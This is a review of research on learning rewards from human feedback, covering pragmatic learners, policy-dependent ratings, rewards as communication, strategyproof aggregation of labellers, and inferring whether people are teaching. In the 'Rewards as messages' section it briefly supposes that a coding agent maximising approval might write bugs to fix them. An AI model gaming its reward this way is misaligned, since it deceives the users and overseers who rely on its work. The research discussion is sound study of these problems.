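When developers choose the prompts and a model generates the answers, the selection of pairs doesn't show what the labeller wants to convey. Developers might show mostly close calls, for example, because the reward model is least certain about them. A pragmatic learner that assumed the labeller had chosen the pairs would mistakenly treat the lack of clear-cut ones as a sign of what the labeller meant.

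Ratings and written answers give people more freedom than plain choices between answers. A labeller using a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" can exaggerate a preference in a single label, while one who only picks the better answer can do so only over many labels. Someone who writes an answer can choose what to include and stress. If they begin an answer about a medicine with a warning, they may be showing the model that warnings matter, or that may just be how they write.

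When labellers follow written guidelines, their labels also reflect the guideline writer's choices. The writer was teaching deliberately, but was teaching the labellers rather than the reward model. Suppose the writer tells labellers to mark down unsupported claims and rude language but doesn't mention flattery. Labellers who follow the guidelines strictly will show no preference against flattery, even if they dislike it. The reward model will then learn that flattery is harmless, although neither the labellers nor the guideline writer meant to teach that.

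### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues' framework for treating many kinds of feedback as roughly rational choices is called *reward-rational choice*. For each kind, the designer specifies a set of options C and a function ψ that translates each option into a course of behaviour. The probability that the person picks option c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

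where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours on offer. With a correction, they are what the robot did and what the person changed it to. With an emergency stop, the person can press the button or leave it alone, and pressing it translates into a robot that halts and stays where it is.

The formula assumes that people pick an option because they like the behaviour it stands for, which can misrepresent someone who is trying to communicate. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee across a rug, and its owner presses the stop button to make it go round the rug instead. The owner rates a few drips on the rug at −1 and never getting the coffee at −5. With β = 1, the formula gives this owner less than a 2 per cent chance of pressing the button. A literal learner that sees the button pressed will infer that dripping on the rug is probably worse than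 never delivering the coffee.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this framework in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* to compare kinds of feedback from an ideal teacher. When the teacher gave five pieces of feedback of a single kind in a small grid, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions. A demonstration shows that, in every state it visits, the chosen action is at least as good as every alternative, while a comparison, correction or stop shows only that one option is at least as good as another. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most reward functions, because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones.

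Comparisons lose some of this advantage in language-model training, where labellers usually compare answers to the same prompt. In Larian and colleagues' terms, such comparisons are more like corrections, which only compare paths from the same starting point and provably rule out fewer reward functions. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same limitation, because its predicted choices would not change if every answer to one prompt scored 5 points higher. These labels therefore can't show whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another.

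The choice of environment also matters, because Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave an ambiguity that feedback in another would resolve. Their teaching algorithm therefore picks informative environments first, then feedback within them. They tested it on two sets of 50 simulated grids, one plain and one with lava, and held out ten grids from each. On the held-out plain grids, a learner taught this way lost no reward, while a learner given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did substantially worse. On the held-out lava grids, the taught learner lost almost no reward.

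Emergency stops worked better than comparisons in the lava grids when the researchers chose the feedback at random. Stops tended to happen just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random paths seldom differed in how much lava they touched. Feedback can therefore be concentrated on what matters even when no one intends to teach. The teacher was a program that had access to the true reward and made no mistakes, and the learner used a standard IRL method that didn't account for how feedback was selected. As with Brown and Niekum's machine teaching, the benefit came from better evidence and didn't require a pragmatic learner.

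### Ratings that depend on what the learner was doing before

A labeller who wants to correct a model has to react to its current behaviour, and people who train a learner by rating its actions do so. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on green cells. They told each person that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and for two rounds the dog behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green cells but was longer than necessary. After each step, people rated the dog on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous reward).

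| How the dog had behaved before | Average rating of the same first step in round three |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People who had seen worse steps praised this one, and everyone else punished it. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not significant. A learner that treats ratings as noisy readings of a fixed score would conclude that the step was good in one group and bad in the other two.

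MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people rate how much better an action is than what the learner would usually do. The standard measure of this is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q and V are calculated as if the learner otherwise keeps to its current policy. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. While the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 5, so the trainer praises it. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −5. Praise for the best action fades towards zero as the learner adopts it. This could explain why trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on, although they may also get tired.

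The dog ratings don't quite fit this account. A dog that repeats its usual "alright" step is doing no better or worse than before, so the advantage is zero. But people rated that step −18.3, perhaps to punish the dog for ignoring two rounds of feedback.

Mistaking such ratings for fixed scores can undo earlier training. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) contrasts TAMER, which fits a fixed score to all the feedback so far, with COACH, which treats feedback as the advantage under the current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues, who introduced COACH, trained a small wheeled robot with both methods. Using TAMER, the trainer gave many quick rewards for staying still when a ball was in view, then taught the robot to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded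 it once for this, it drove forward. If the earlier rewards had added up to 10, for example, TAMER would treat a single reward of 1 as evidence that staying still was worth much less than previously estimated.

With COACH, any reward for staying still strengthens that behaviour. The robot learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but neither of the two that built on earlier training. One of the researchers trained the robot, so the experiment doesn't show how well COACH would work for someone who didn't know the method.

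Pairwise comparisons avoid part of this problem. If a labeller's expectations rise as a chatbot improves, they may rate every answer lower, and a reward model trained on ratings from both periods would mix two standards. When the labeller instead compares two answers to the same prompt, higher expectations lower their opinion of both equally, so the difference between the answers stays the same. Comparisons don't correct for a labeller who picks the shorter answer 90 times in 100 to make a point, because that labeller has changed the difference itself.

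### Rewards as messages

People may not even intend a reward as something for the learner to maximise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, contrasted two kinds of learner. One tries to collect as much reward as possible. The other takes each reward or punishment as a sign of whether an action was right, and applies Bayes' rule to work out which policy π* the teacher has in mind:

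P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(f | s, a, π*)

The product runs over the actions so far, and f is the feedback the teacher gave for taking action a in state s.

The two learners respond very differently to some natural patterns of feedback. Suppose a dog's owner wants it to walk three steps along a path and into the house. She gives it a biscuit, worth 1 point, for each step towards the house, and does nothing when it steps back. A dog that takes the biscuits as signs of what she wants learns to go inside. A dog that wants as many biscuits as possible does better by stepping forward and back forever, which earns about 10.3 points with a discount factor of 0.95, than by going straight in, which earns about 2.9. Researchers call this a *positive reward cycle*. To cancel the gain, the owner would have to punish each backward step by about 1.05 points.

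Someone who thought of feedback as reward for the dog to maximise would avoid creating such cycles, or remove them once the dog began to exploit them. Ho and colleagues tested whether people do this in three sets of experiments. People gave feedback on individual actions by virtual dogs in the first, trained a virtual dog programmed to improve over time in the second, and trained real learning algorithms in the third. Some of these algorithms maximised reward, while others treated feedback as communication. In all three sets, people were strongly biased towards using feedback to communicate.

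Another study, *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one. If so, the size of a penalty may be a poor guide to how bad the punisher thinks the action was.

RLHF trains the language model to obtain as much predicted approval as it can, so it treats approval as a reward to maximise rather than as information about which actions are right. This may not matter for a single answer, since Ho and colleagues point out that the two interpretations lead to the same behaviour when the learner makes only one choice. Over a long task, the behaviour can differ. A labeller might approve each time a coding agent fixes a bug, meaning only that fixing bugs is right, but an agent that maximised approval would get more of it by writing bugs to fix.

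### What a labeller leaves unsaid

If a choice alone conveys little of what the labeller means, developers can ask for more. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two items they preferred and which features had mattered. Their learner treats any feature the person didn't mention as irrelevant to that choice, and creates new comparisons by swapping the values of those features between the two items while keeping the label the same.

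One answer can produce many comparisons in this way. Suppose two mushrooms differ in six features, and someone prefers the first because of its colour and smell. There are 15 ways to swap one or more of the other four features, so the learner gets 15 extra comparisons. In another part of the method, people say which mushroom they prefer on each feature separately.

Peng and colleagues first tested this with simulated users who answered perfectly. The full method needed fewer comparisons than the standard one to learn an accurate reward, and its advantage was greatest when few features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task in which the language model GPT-4 extracted the features from descriptions written by real people. In a study with 36 people, 12 for each kind of question, those who gave descriptions did not take significantly longer or report more frustration than those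 who only compared mushrooms.

These results don't isolate the value of the teaching assumption, because the standard learner never received the descriptions. The improvement could come from knowing which features people mentioned, from treating the rest as irrelevant, or from both. An experiment could separate these effects by giving two reward models the same descriptions and training only one to treat a feature's omission as evidence that it is irrelevant. The experiment would also have to use real text, since the learners here were simple linear models, and Peng and colleagues note that features such as toxicity are hard to swap between two pieces of writing.

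Treating what a labeller leaves unmentioned as evidence can also mislead the learner. Suppose a labeller prefers a clear, correct answer to a muddled, slightly wrong one, and explains only that it was clearer. After the swap, the learner has a new comparison in which a clear, slightly wrong answer beats a muddled, correct one. The labeller may not agree with that comparison, since they may have missed the mistake or thought it too obvious to mention. Peng and colleagues limit the damage by swapping only values that appear in the pair, so the learner doesn't conclude that correctness never matters.

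### Written answers as samples

In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers and developers train the model to imitate those answers. Training maximises the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the written answers, Π π(yᵢ | xᵢ), where yᵢ is the answer to question xᵢ. This treats the answers as independent samples from a single distribution of answers given questions.

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong target. A maths question may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method and wording, and the model needs only one. They assume that the true standard of correctness is one of a limited set of candidates, but nothing about how the writer chooses among correct answers. Under these conditions, maximising likelihood can fail even when every written answer is correct.

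In the simplest example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. One candidate standard accepts only 0, and the other accepts both. The strict standard is the true one, so the expert always writes 0. A model that may use any policy allowed by either standard can fit these answers perfectly and still answer 1 to a new question, because the expert's answers don't rule out the lenient standard.

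A learner that assumed random draws from the correct answers would avoid this mistake. By the size principle, each 0 would favour the strict standard by 2 to 1. But that learner can fail when the expert always gives the same answer. Suppose a single question has 20 possible answers. The true standard accepts 11 of them and a rival accepts 10, with only one answer in common, and the expert always writes that one. Each demonstration shifts the learner's odds towards the rival by 11 to 10, because the rival accepts fewer answers. After 100 demonstrations, the learner favours the rival by nearly 14,000 to 1. If it then picks at random from the answers the rival accepts, it will be right 10 per cent of the time. Joshi and colleagues prove that failures of this kind can be arbitrarily severe, however many demonstrations the learner sees.

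The learner reaches the wrong standard faster if it assumes that the expert is teaching than if it assumes random sampling. A teacher with the true standard in mind would usually have chosen one of the ten answers that only that standard accepts. With α = 1, each demonstration therefore favours the rival standard by 1.21 to 1, the square of the ratio for random draws. Both assumptions mislead the learner because the expert is neither sampling at random nor teaching.

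The method that Joshi and colleagues propose makes neither assumption. It gives every candidate standard an equal weight to begin with. For each question, it picks the answer with the most support, adding up the weights of the standards that accept it. Then it sees the expert's answer and updates the weights:

- A standard that rejects the expert's answer drops to zero.
- A standard that accepts both answers keeps its weight.
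- A standard that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's doubles its weight.

In the example with 20 answers, this learner picks the shared answer straight away because both standards accept it. It never makes a mistake and doesn't need to find out which standard is true.

To prove that the learner makes few mistakes in general, first note that the total weight never rises. The learner's answer had the most support, so doubling can't add more weight than elimination removes. The true standard is never eliminated, and its weight doubles with every mistake, reaching 2^M after M mistakes. That weight can't exceed the starting total, so M is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. With 1,024 candidates, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, while a simple majority vote among the standards that are still possible could make more than 500.

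A version of this guarantee also covers new questions, as long as the questions are independent random draws. The expert may choose any correct answers, even with the learner in mind or in response to what has happened so far. But the guarantee no longer holds if the expert selects the questions, for instance by answering only the ones they find interesting.

The method has limits as a substitute for reward modelling. It learns to give good answers but doesn't identify the reward function, and Joshi and colleagues say demonstrations alone can't identify it in this setting. The method as they describe it also keeps a separate weight for every candidate, which would be impossible if the candidates were all the possible settings of a large neural network.

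### Labellers who want to tilt the result

Teachers exaggerate so that the learner will do what teacher and learner both want. When a developer combines labels from many people, a labeller may instead exaggerate to move the result toward their own preferences at the others' expense. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method *strategyproof* if no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences, and they show that existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof.

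They give an example with two labellers, which we can apply to a chatbot. Answer A scores 1/2 for detail and 1/2 for warmth, while answer B scores 3/4 for detail and 0 for warmth. One labeller cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. If both are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 3/4, so the chatbot learns to give A. Now suppose the labeller who likes detail pretends to dislike warmth as strongly as they like detail. Their reported value for A falls to 0, which lowers A's total to 1/2. B's total is still 3/4, so the chatbot learns to give B. The labeller who lied gains 1/4, and the other loses 1/2.

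The lie would be hard to spot. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an honest labeller with this preference would pick A over B about 44 times in 100, and the dishonest one would pick it about 32 times. Someone who honestly disliked warmth would produce the same labels as the dishonest labeller.

A pragmatic learner could make things worse when the labeller is strategic. The teaching equations assume that the person wants the learner to infer their true preference, so the learner would look for the preference that the labels convey most clearly, which for a strategic labeller is the false one. To correct for this, the learner would already need to know the labeller's true preference, which is what it is trying to infer.

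In the worst case, one strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with a labeller who claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody but happens to go with the answer they want. However, with k labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between the same two options every time. Both kinds of rule can ignore what nearly everyone wants.

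Their compromise is to estimate each labeller's weights separately and take the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose five labellers value brevity at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.48 and the median is 0.5. If the last labeller claims a value of 8, the mean rises to 1.92 but the median stays at 0.5. The method is only approximately strategyproof, but the bound on what a labeller can gain by lying halves each time the number of labels quadruples. The guarantee requires that the model can vary each feature independently. This may not hold for text, where a shorter answer usually has less detail.

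The median gives the same protection against a well-meaning labeller who exaggerates to correct a long-winded chatbot, and nobody has to work out why the labeller exaggerated. But using the median would also mean ignoring the fifth labeller's 8 if it were an honest report from someone who can't use long answers.

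## Learners that work out whether they are being taught

A learner can infer whether a person is teaching at the same time as it infers the reward, so the designer doesn't have to decide this in advance. The designer can also try to change what people do by telling them how to teach or training them to answer the way the learner expects.

### Inferring the reward and the intent together

Let φ stand for how the person chooses their behaviour, such as "just crossing the park" or "teaching a literal learner". The learner then applies Bayes' rule to both unknowns at once:

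P(R, φ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, φ) P(R) P(φ)

Summing the result over every φ gives the learner's belief about the reward alone. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, proposed this as an alternative to the usual practice of giving the robot one fixed strategy for every user.

In the park, suppose the learner starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden and even odds that the person is teaching with α = 1. If the grass is allowed, a commuter takes the pavement half the time and a teacher a quarter of the time, so the learner expects a pavement crossing with probability 3/8. After seeing one, it gives a ban a probability of 1 / (1 + 3/8) = 8/11, or 0.73. This lies between the literal learner's 0.67 and the pragmatic learner's 0.80. On the log score used earlier, it does nearly as well as the right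 fixed learner for either kind of person:

| | Commuter | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | −0.477 | −0.340 |
| Learner that infers intent | −0.484 | −0.322 |
| Pragmatic learner | −0.514 | −0.313 |

A learner that works out whether it is being taught beats both fixed learners on average if between 27 and 77 per cent of people teach. Outside that range, one of the fixed learners does better unless the designer adjusts the starting odds.

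Watching the same person take more walks does not always reveal whether they are teaching. If they cross the grass five times, the learner's belief that they are teaching rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If they keep to the pavement five times, that belief ends at 0.49, because commuters and teachers both avoid a forbidden lawn.

Losey and O'Malley's example is a robot that sorts screws into short and long. In each round the person points to one short screw, chosen either at random or deliberately as the longest short one, which best marks the boundary. In a version without noise, the screws have lengths 1 to 10 and every boundary is equally likely. If the person points to the screw of length 4, then 4 is the longest short screw if the choice was deliberate, while the boundary could be anywhere from 4 up if it was random. A learner that starts with even odds between the two now gives deliberate choice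 a probability of 0.48. If the person points to length 4 again in the next round, the probability rises to 0.84, and a third time brings it to 0.97. Pointing to length 2 in any later round would rule out deliberate choice.

In simulations with 100,000 users whose choices were noisy, the learner that inferred intent made fewer sorting errors than learners with either fixed assumption. It also recovered from a wrong prior. When 90 per cent of users chose deliberately but the learner began at even odds, it eventually sorted as well as a learner that was given each user's strategy.

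Losey and O'Malley then simulated people demonstrating a policy on a grid, with a bias towards or away from squares with high immediate reward. A learner that inferred the bias lost less reward than learners that assumed an extreme bias in either direction. But the comparison left out the ordinary literal learner, which assumes no bias, so the grid results don't show that inferring the bias is better than taking the demonstrations literally.

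In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues applied the idea to real demonstrations using an "uncertain pragmatic observer", a model that accounts for both what the demonstrator knows about the task and whether they mean to inform anyone. With the coloured tiles, the model's probability that someone was trying to inform was on average 0.09 higher for people showing the task than for people just doing it. With the jumper tiles, the difference was 0.17. Both differences were statistically significant, but perfect detection would give a difference of 1, so a demonstration was only weak evidence of intent.

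Combining many demonstrations from one person may show more clearly whether they are teaching. On the coloured grid, the teaching model fitted better than the literal model for 70 per cent of the people asked to teach, but for only about 10 per cent of the others. If the two groups are the same size, someone whose moves fit the teaching model better therefore has a 0.87 probability of having been asked to teach. However, Milli and Dragan fitted both models using the true reward function, which a robot still learning the reward doesn't have.

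Inferring intent also takes more computation, because the learner has to evaluate every reward function under every strategy. The list of strategies has to include something close to what people do. Milli and Dragan's mixture of the literal and teaching models did not improve inference from real people, so combining two imperfect models does not guarantee a better learner.

### What counts as evidence of teaching

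Loops and detours can be a sign of teaching, but only if the observer can learn something from them. Stepping back and forth on a white tile is more likely to be a slip, because everyone already knows that white tiles are safe. The way someone performs an action can also be a sign of teaching. In an example from Ho and colleagues, an adult showing a child how to tie shoes ties them slowly, exaggerates the movements, and pauses at the important steps or repeats them.

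People also signal teaching directly, through eye contact or by saying so. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Király and others in which infants watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with their head. The adult first made eye contact with some of the infants and called them by name. These infants copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands had been free than if the adult had been holding a blanket. Among infants who received neither signal, whether the adult's hands were free made no detectable difference.

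In Ho and colleagues' model, a literal learner concludes that an adult who uses their head while their hands are free has probably made a mistake, since using a hand would be easier. Given the signal, a pragmatic learner can instead infer that the adult wanted to show that using the head matters.

A learner that tries to work out whether it is being taught can mistake a real error for teaching. Suppose a novice who keeps pressing the wrong key loops on an orange tile. A teacher would do that 30 per cent of the time, a skilled person doing the task 1 per cent, and a novice like this one 15 per cent. A learner that considers only the teacher and the skilled person, and starts by treating them as equally likely, becomes 97 per cent sure that it is being taught. If it also considers the novice, and starts by treating all three as equally likely, it becomes only 65 per cent sure. The overconfident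 learner will then read meaning into the colours the novice never visited.

In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) propose inferring a person's skill together with their reward function, so that a robot can work out what a novice wanted even when the demonstration fell short. A learner could infer skill, teaching intent and reward together, but it would need to see enough behaviour to tell clumsiness from teaching. A teacher's detours should depend on what the observer doesn't know yet, unlike a novice's errors, so the learner could look for that difference.

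An announcement such as "Look, watch this" is much easier to interpret than a loop. But it doesn't show how well the person will teach, or which part of the demonstration they mean to teach. Ho and colleagues also point out that a demonstrator who knows the observer is unsure might add movements just to show that they are trying to communicate. A learner whose model of teaching leaves this out could mistake those movements for part of the lesson.

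### Whether the teacher knows the answer and wants to help

Someone who means to teach may be wrong, and someone who knows the answer may want to mislead. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, modelled how young children deal with both possibilities when people tell them the names of objects. The child sees only the label ℓ that the informant gives. From it, the child infers the correct label s, whether the informant is knowledgeable (k), and whether the informant is helpful (h):

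P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(s) P(k) P(h) Σ P(ℓ | b, h) P(b | s, k)

The sum runs over b, which is what the informant believes. A knowledgeable informant believes the correct label, and an ignorant one is equally likely to believe any of the possible labels. The informant then chooses a label according to

P(ℓ | b, h) ∝ P_learner(b | ℓ, h)^h

This is the teaching equation with h in place of α. A helpful informant has h = 1, while an unhelpful one has h = −1 and so avoids labels that would lead the learner to the informant's own belief.

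The learner should ignore an informant who doesn't know the answer, but do the opposite of what a knowledgeable liar suggests. If a sweet is under one of two cups, a liar who always points to the wrong cup is as informative as an honest person.

To tell a liar from an ignorant informant, the learner needs questions whose answers it already knows. Suppose there are four possible labels. A liar never gives the right one, while an ignorant informant guesses and is wrong three times in four. If the two are equally likely at first, three wrong answers in a row raise the probability that the informant is a liar to 0.70, and ten raise it to 0.95.

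Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four published experiments on four-year-olds. The model fitted best with a moderate expectation that people are knowledgeable and helpful (0.6 for each), and its predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.82. In one of the experiments, by Mascaro and Sperber, a puppet looked under two cups and pointed to one. After an adult warned them that the puppet was a big liar, four-year-olds chose the other cup about 77 per cent of the time. Three-year-olds kept trusting the puppet. The model could reproduce this with a stronger expectation of helpfulness (0.9), though the younger children may not have understood the word "liar".

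A pragmatic learner that assumes people are helpful holds that assumption even more strongly than the three-year-olds, and no warning can change it. The remedy is harder to apply to preferences than to labels. A developer can mix factual comparisons with known answers into an annotator's work, but has no known answer for which tone of voice the annotator likes. A dishonest annotator could also answer the check questions truthfully and lie on the rest. Shafto and colleagues model deception only in informants who always try to mislead, and leave those who lie selectively to future work.

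### Telling people how to teach

Asking people to teach takes little effort, and on the coloured grid it made even a literal learner more accurate. But it can produce the wrong data when a developer wants to know what annotators themselves prefer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they believed they were shaping a learning system. They sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil norms they wanted the system to have.

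More detailed instructions can improve the teaching itself. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, asked 160 people online to teach a simulated robot a category of cartoon faces, such as "angry face". Each face had 8 or 16 features with two possible values, and only some of the features mattered. The researchers offered half the participants a chance of extra pay for teaching well with few examples. They gave the other half a recipe:

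1. Show one angry face.
2. Change every feature that doesn't matter, and show the result, which is still an angry face.
3. Change one feature that does matter, and show the result as a face that isn't angry. Change it back, then do the same for each of the other features that matter.

If two features matter, this takes only four examples, however many irrelevant features there are.

| | Without the recipe | With the recipe |
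|---|---|---|
| People whose examples identified the category exactly | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| People who did so with the fewest possible examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Robot's average accuracy after that number of examples | 0.39 | 0.82 |

The robot kept every category consistent with people's examples and answered "Not sure" when those categories disagreed. It made no assumption about why people chose their examples, so the whole improvement came from better teaching.

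People often misapplied the recipe without noticing. Only 17 of the 80 followed it perfectly, yet 57 reported no problems, so at least 40 must have missed their own mistakes. The software labelled every example correctly, so these mistakes could slow the robot's learning but not mislead it. They could mislead a pragmatic learner that assumed the teacher had followed the recipe. If a teacher forgot to change the ears in the second step, the pragmatic learner would conclude that ears matter, while the literal robot would draw no conclusion about them.

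A recipe also has to suit the particular learner, and for many learners nobody has worked out an efficient one. Cakmak and Thomaz also tried general advice, telling people to vary their positive examples and use near misses as negative ones. For the faces, this worked better than no guidance but less well than the recipe. In another task, people taught a program to recognise polar bears. Some who received the advice chose a panda as a near miss, which makes sense to a person but was not a close case for a program that compared only colours. These learners all sorted examples into categories rather than inferring rewards, although Cakmak and Thomaz report similar benefits from advice in separate work with an IRL learner.

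### Showing people what the machine has learned

Teachers can correct for a learner's peculiarities if they can see what it has learned. Among the people who taught faces without a recipe, 16 said they tested the robot as part of their strategy. A common approach was to give a new example whenever the robot answered "Not sure". Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that this can give teachers a better idea of how the robot learns, but it was slow.

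A robot can also volunteer the information. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had a robot use gestures to ask about what it was unsure of, so that its questions would guide the teacher. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) considers nonverbal feedback from robots that learn by IRL, and suggests that people may expect a robot to infer their objectives because people infer each other's.

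The person then has to interpret the robot, which raises the original problem in reverse. Losey and O'Malley simulated a robot that reaches for a cup or a plate and tries to show a person which one it is reaching for. Some simulated people learned best from direct movements and others from exaggerated ones. By inferring which kind of person it was teaching, the robot taught about as well as an ideal teacher after roughly five steps. But the simulated people reported their exact beliefs to the robot after every movement, which real users can't do.

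Feedback also changes how people behave. Someone who sees that the robot has misunderstood may start to exaggerate, but Losey and O'Malley's inference assumes that each person's strategy stays the same whatever the robot does. They suggest letting the learner gradually discount old evidence about the strategy. This would help the learner keep up with changes, but would also make it slower to become sure of a strategy that hadn't changed.

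Milli and Dragan suggest, without testing it, that simpler robots may be better if people find them easier to teach. A literal learner with a known prior draws the same conclusion from a pavement crossing no matter who makes it. A learner that infers intent may draw a stronger conclusion from one person's crossing than from another's, depending on what each did last week, so its users will find it harder to predict. The face experiment only partly supports the suggestion, because it shows that people with a recipe can teach a simple learner well but doesn't compare that learner with a more complicated one.

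### Training people to fit the learner's model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues go further and try to make people's choices match the formula that the learner assumes. They study comparisons between two short clips of behaviour, for which researchers have used several formulas. In the most common one, people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In another, they prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far each action fell short of the best one available:

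regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

The sum runs over the steps of the clip, and V and Q assume the best possible behaviour afterwards. The two formulas can give different results. For example, winning a lottery brings a high total reward even though buying the ticket was a poor decision.

The participants compared clips of a vehicle making deliveries on a grid, after learning how many points everything was worth. The researchers then checked whether each intervention made people's choices more probable under the intended formula, compared with a control group:

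| Intervention | People per group | Closer to total reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to use the formula | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train them on one task, then test on another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

Displaying the quantity requires already knowing the reward function, so it only shows that people can be influenced. The other interventions are practical but were tested on small groups. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people failed to apply regret to a new task because learning to calculate it had tired them.

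Changing the question is the easiest intervention, and it can shift people's answers in an unintended direction. On a grid where tunnels carried the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider both the points in the clip and the prospects at its end, but the answers moved significantly closer to the regret formula.

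Making people fit the formula better doesn't guarantee a better learned reward function, either. People trained to compare total rewards did so more consistently, but the rewards learned from their choices led to comparatively poor behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the total-reward formula, which can leave the reward function ambiguous even when people follow it. The learned rewards improved in most of the other experiments.

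These formulas differ only when behaviour unfolds over several steps, so the training would make little difference to comparisons between single chatbot answers. It could matter more for agents that carry out long tasks, but even there it may be easier to change the learner than to train the people. In the experiment with a new task, the regret formula fitted untrained people's choices better than the total-reward formula fitted the choices of people trained on it.
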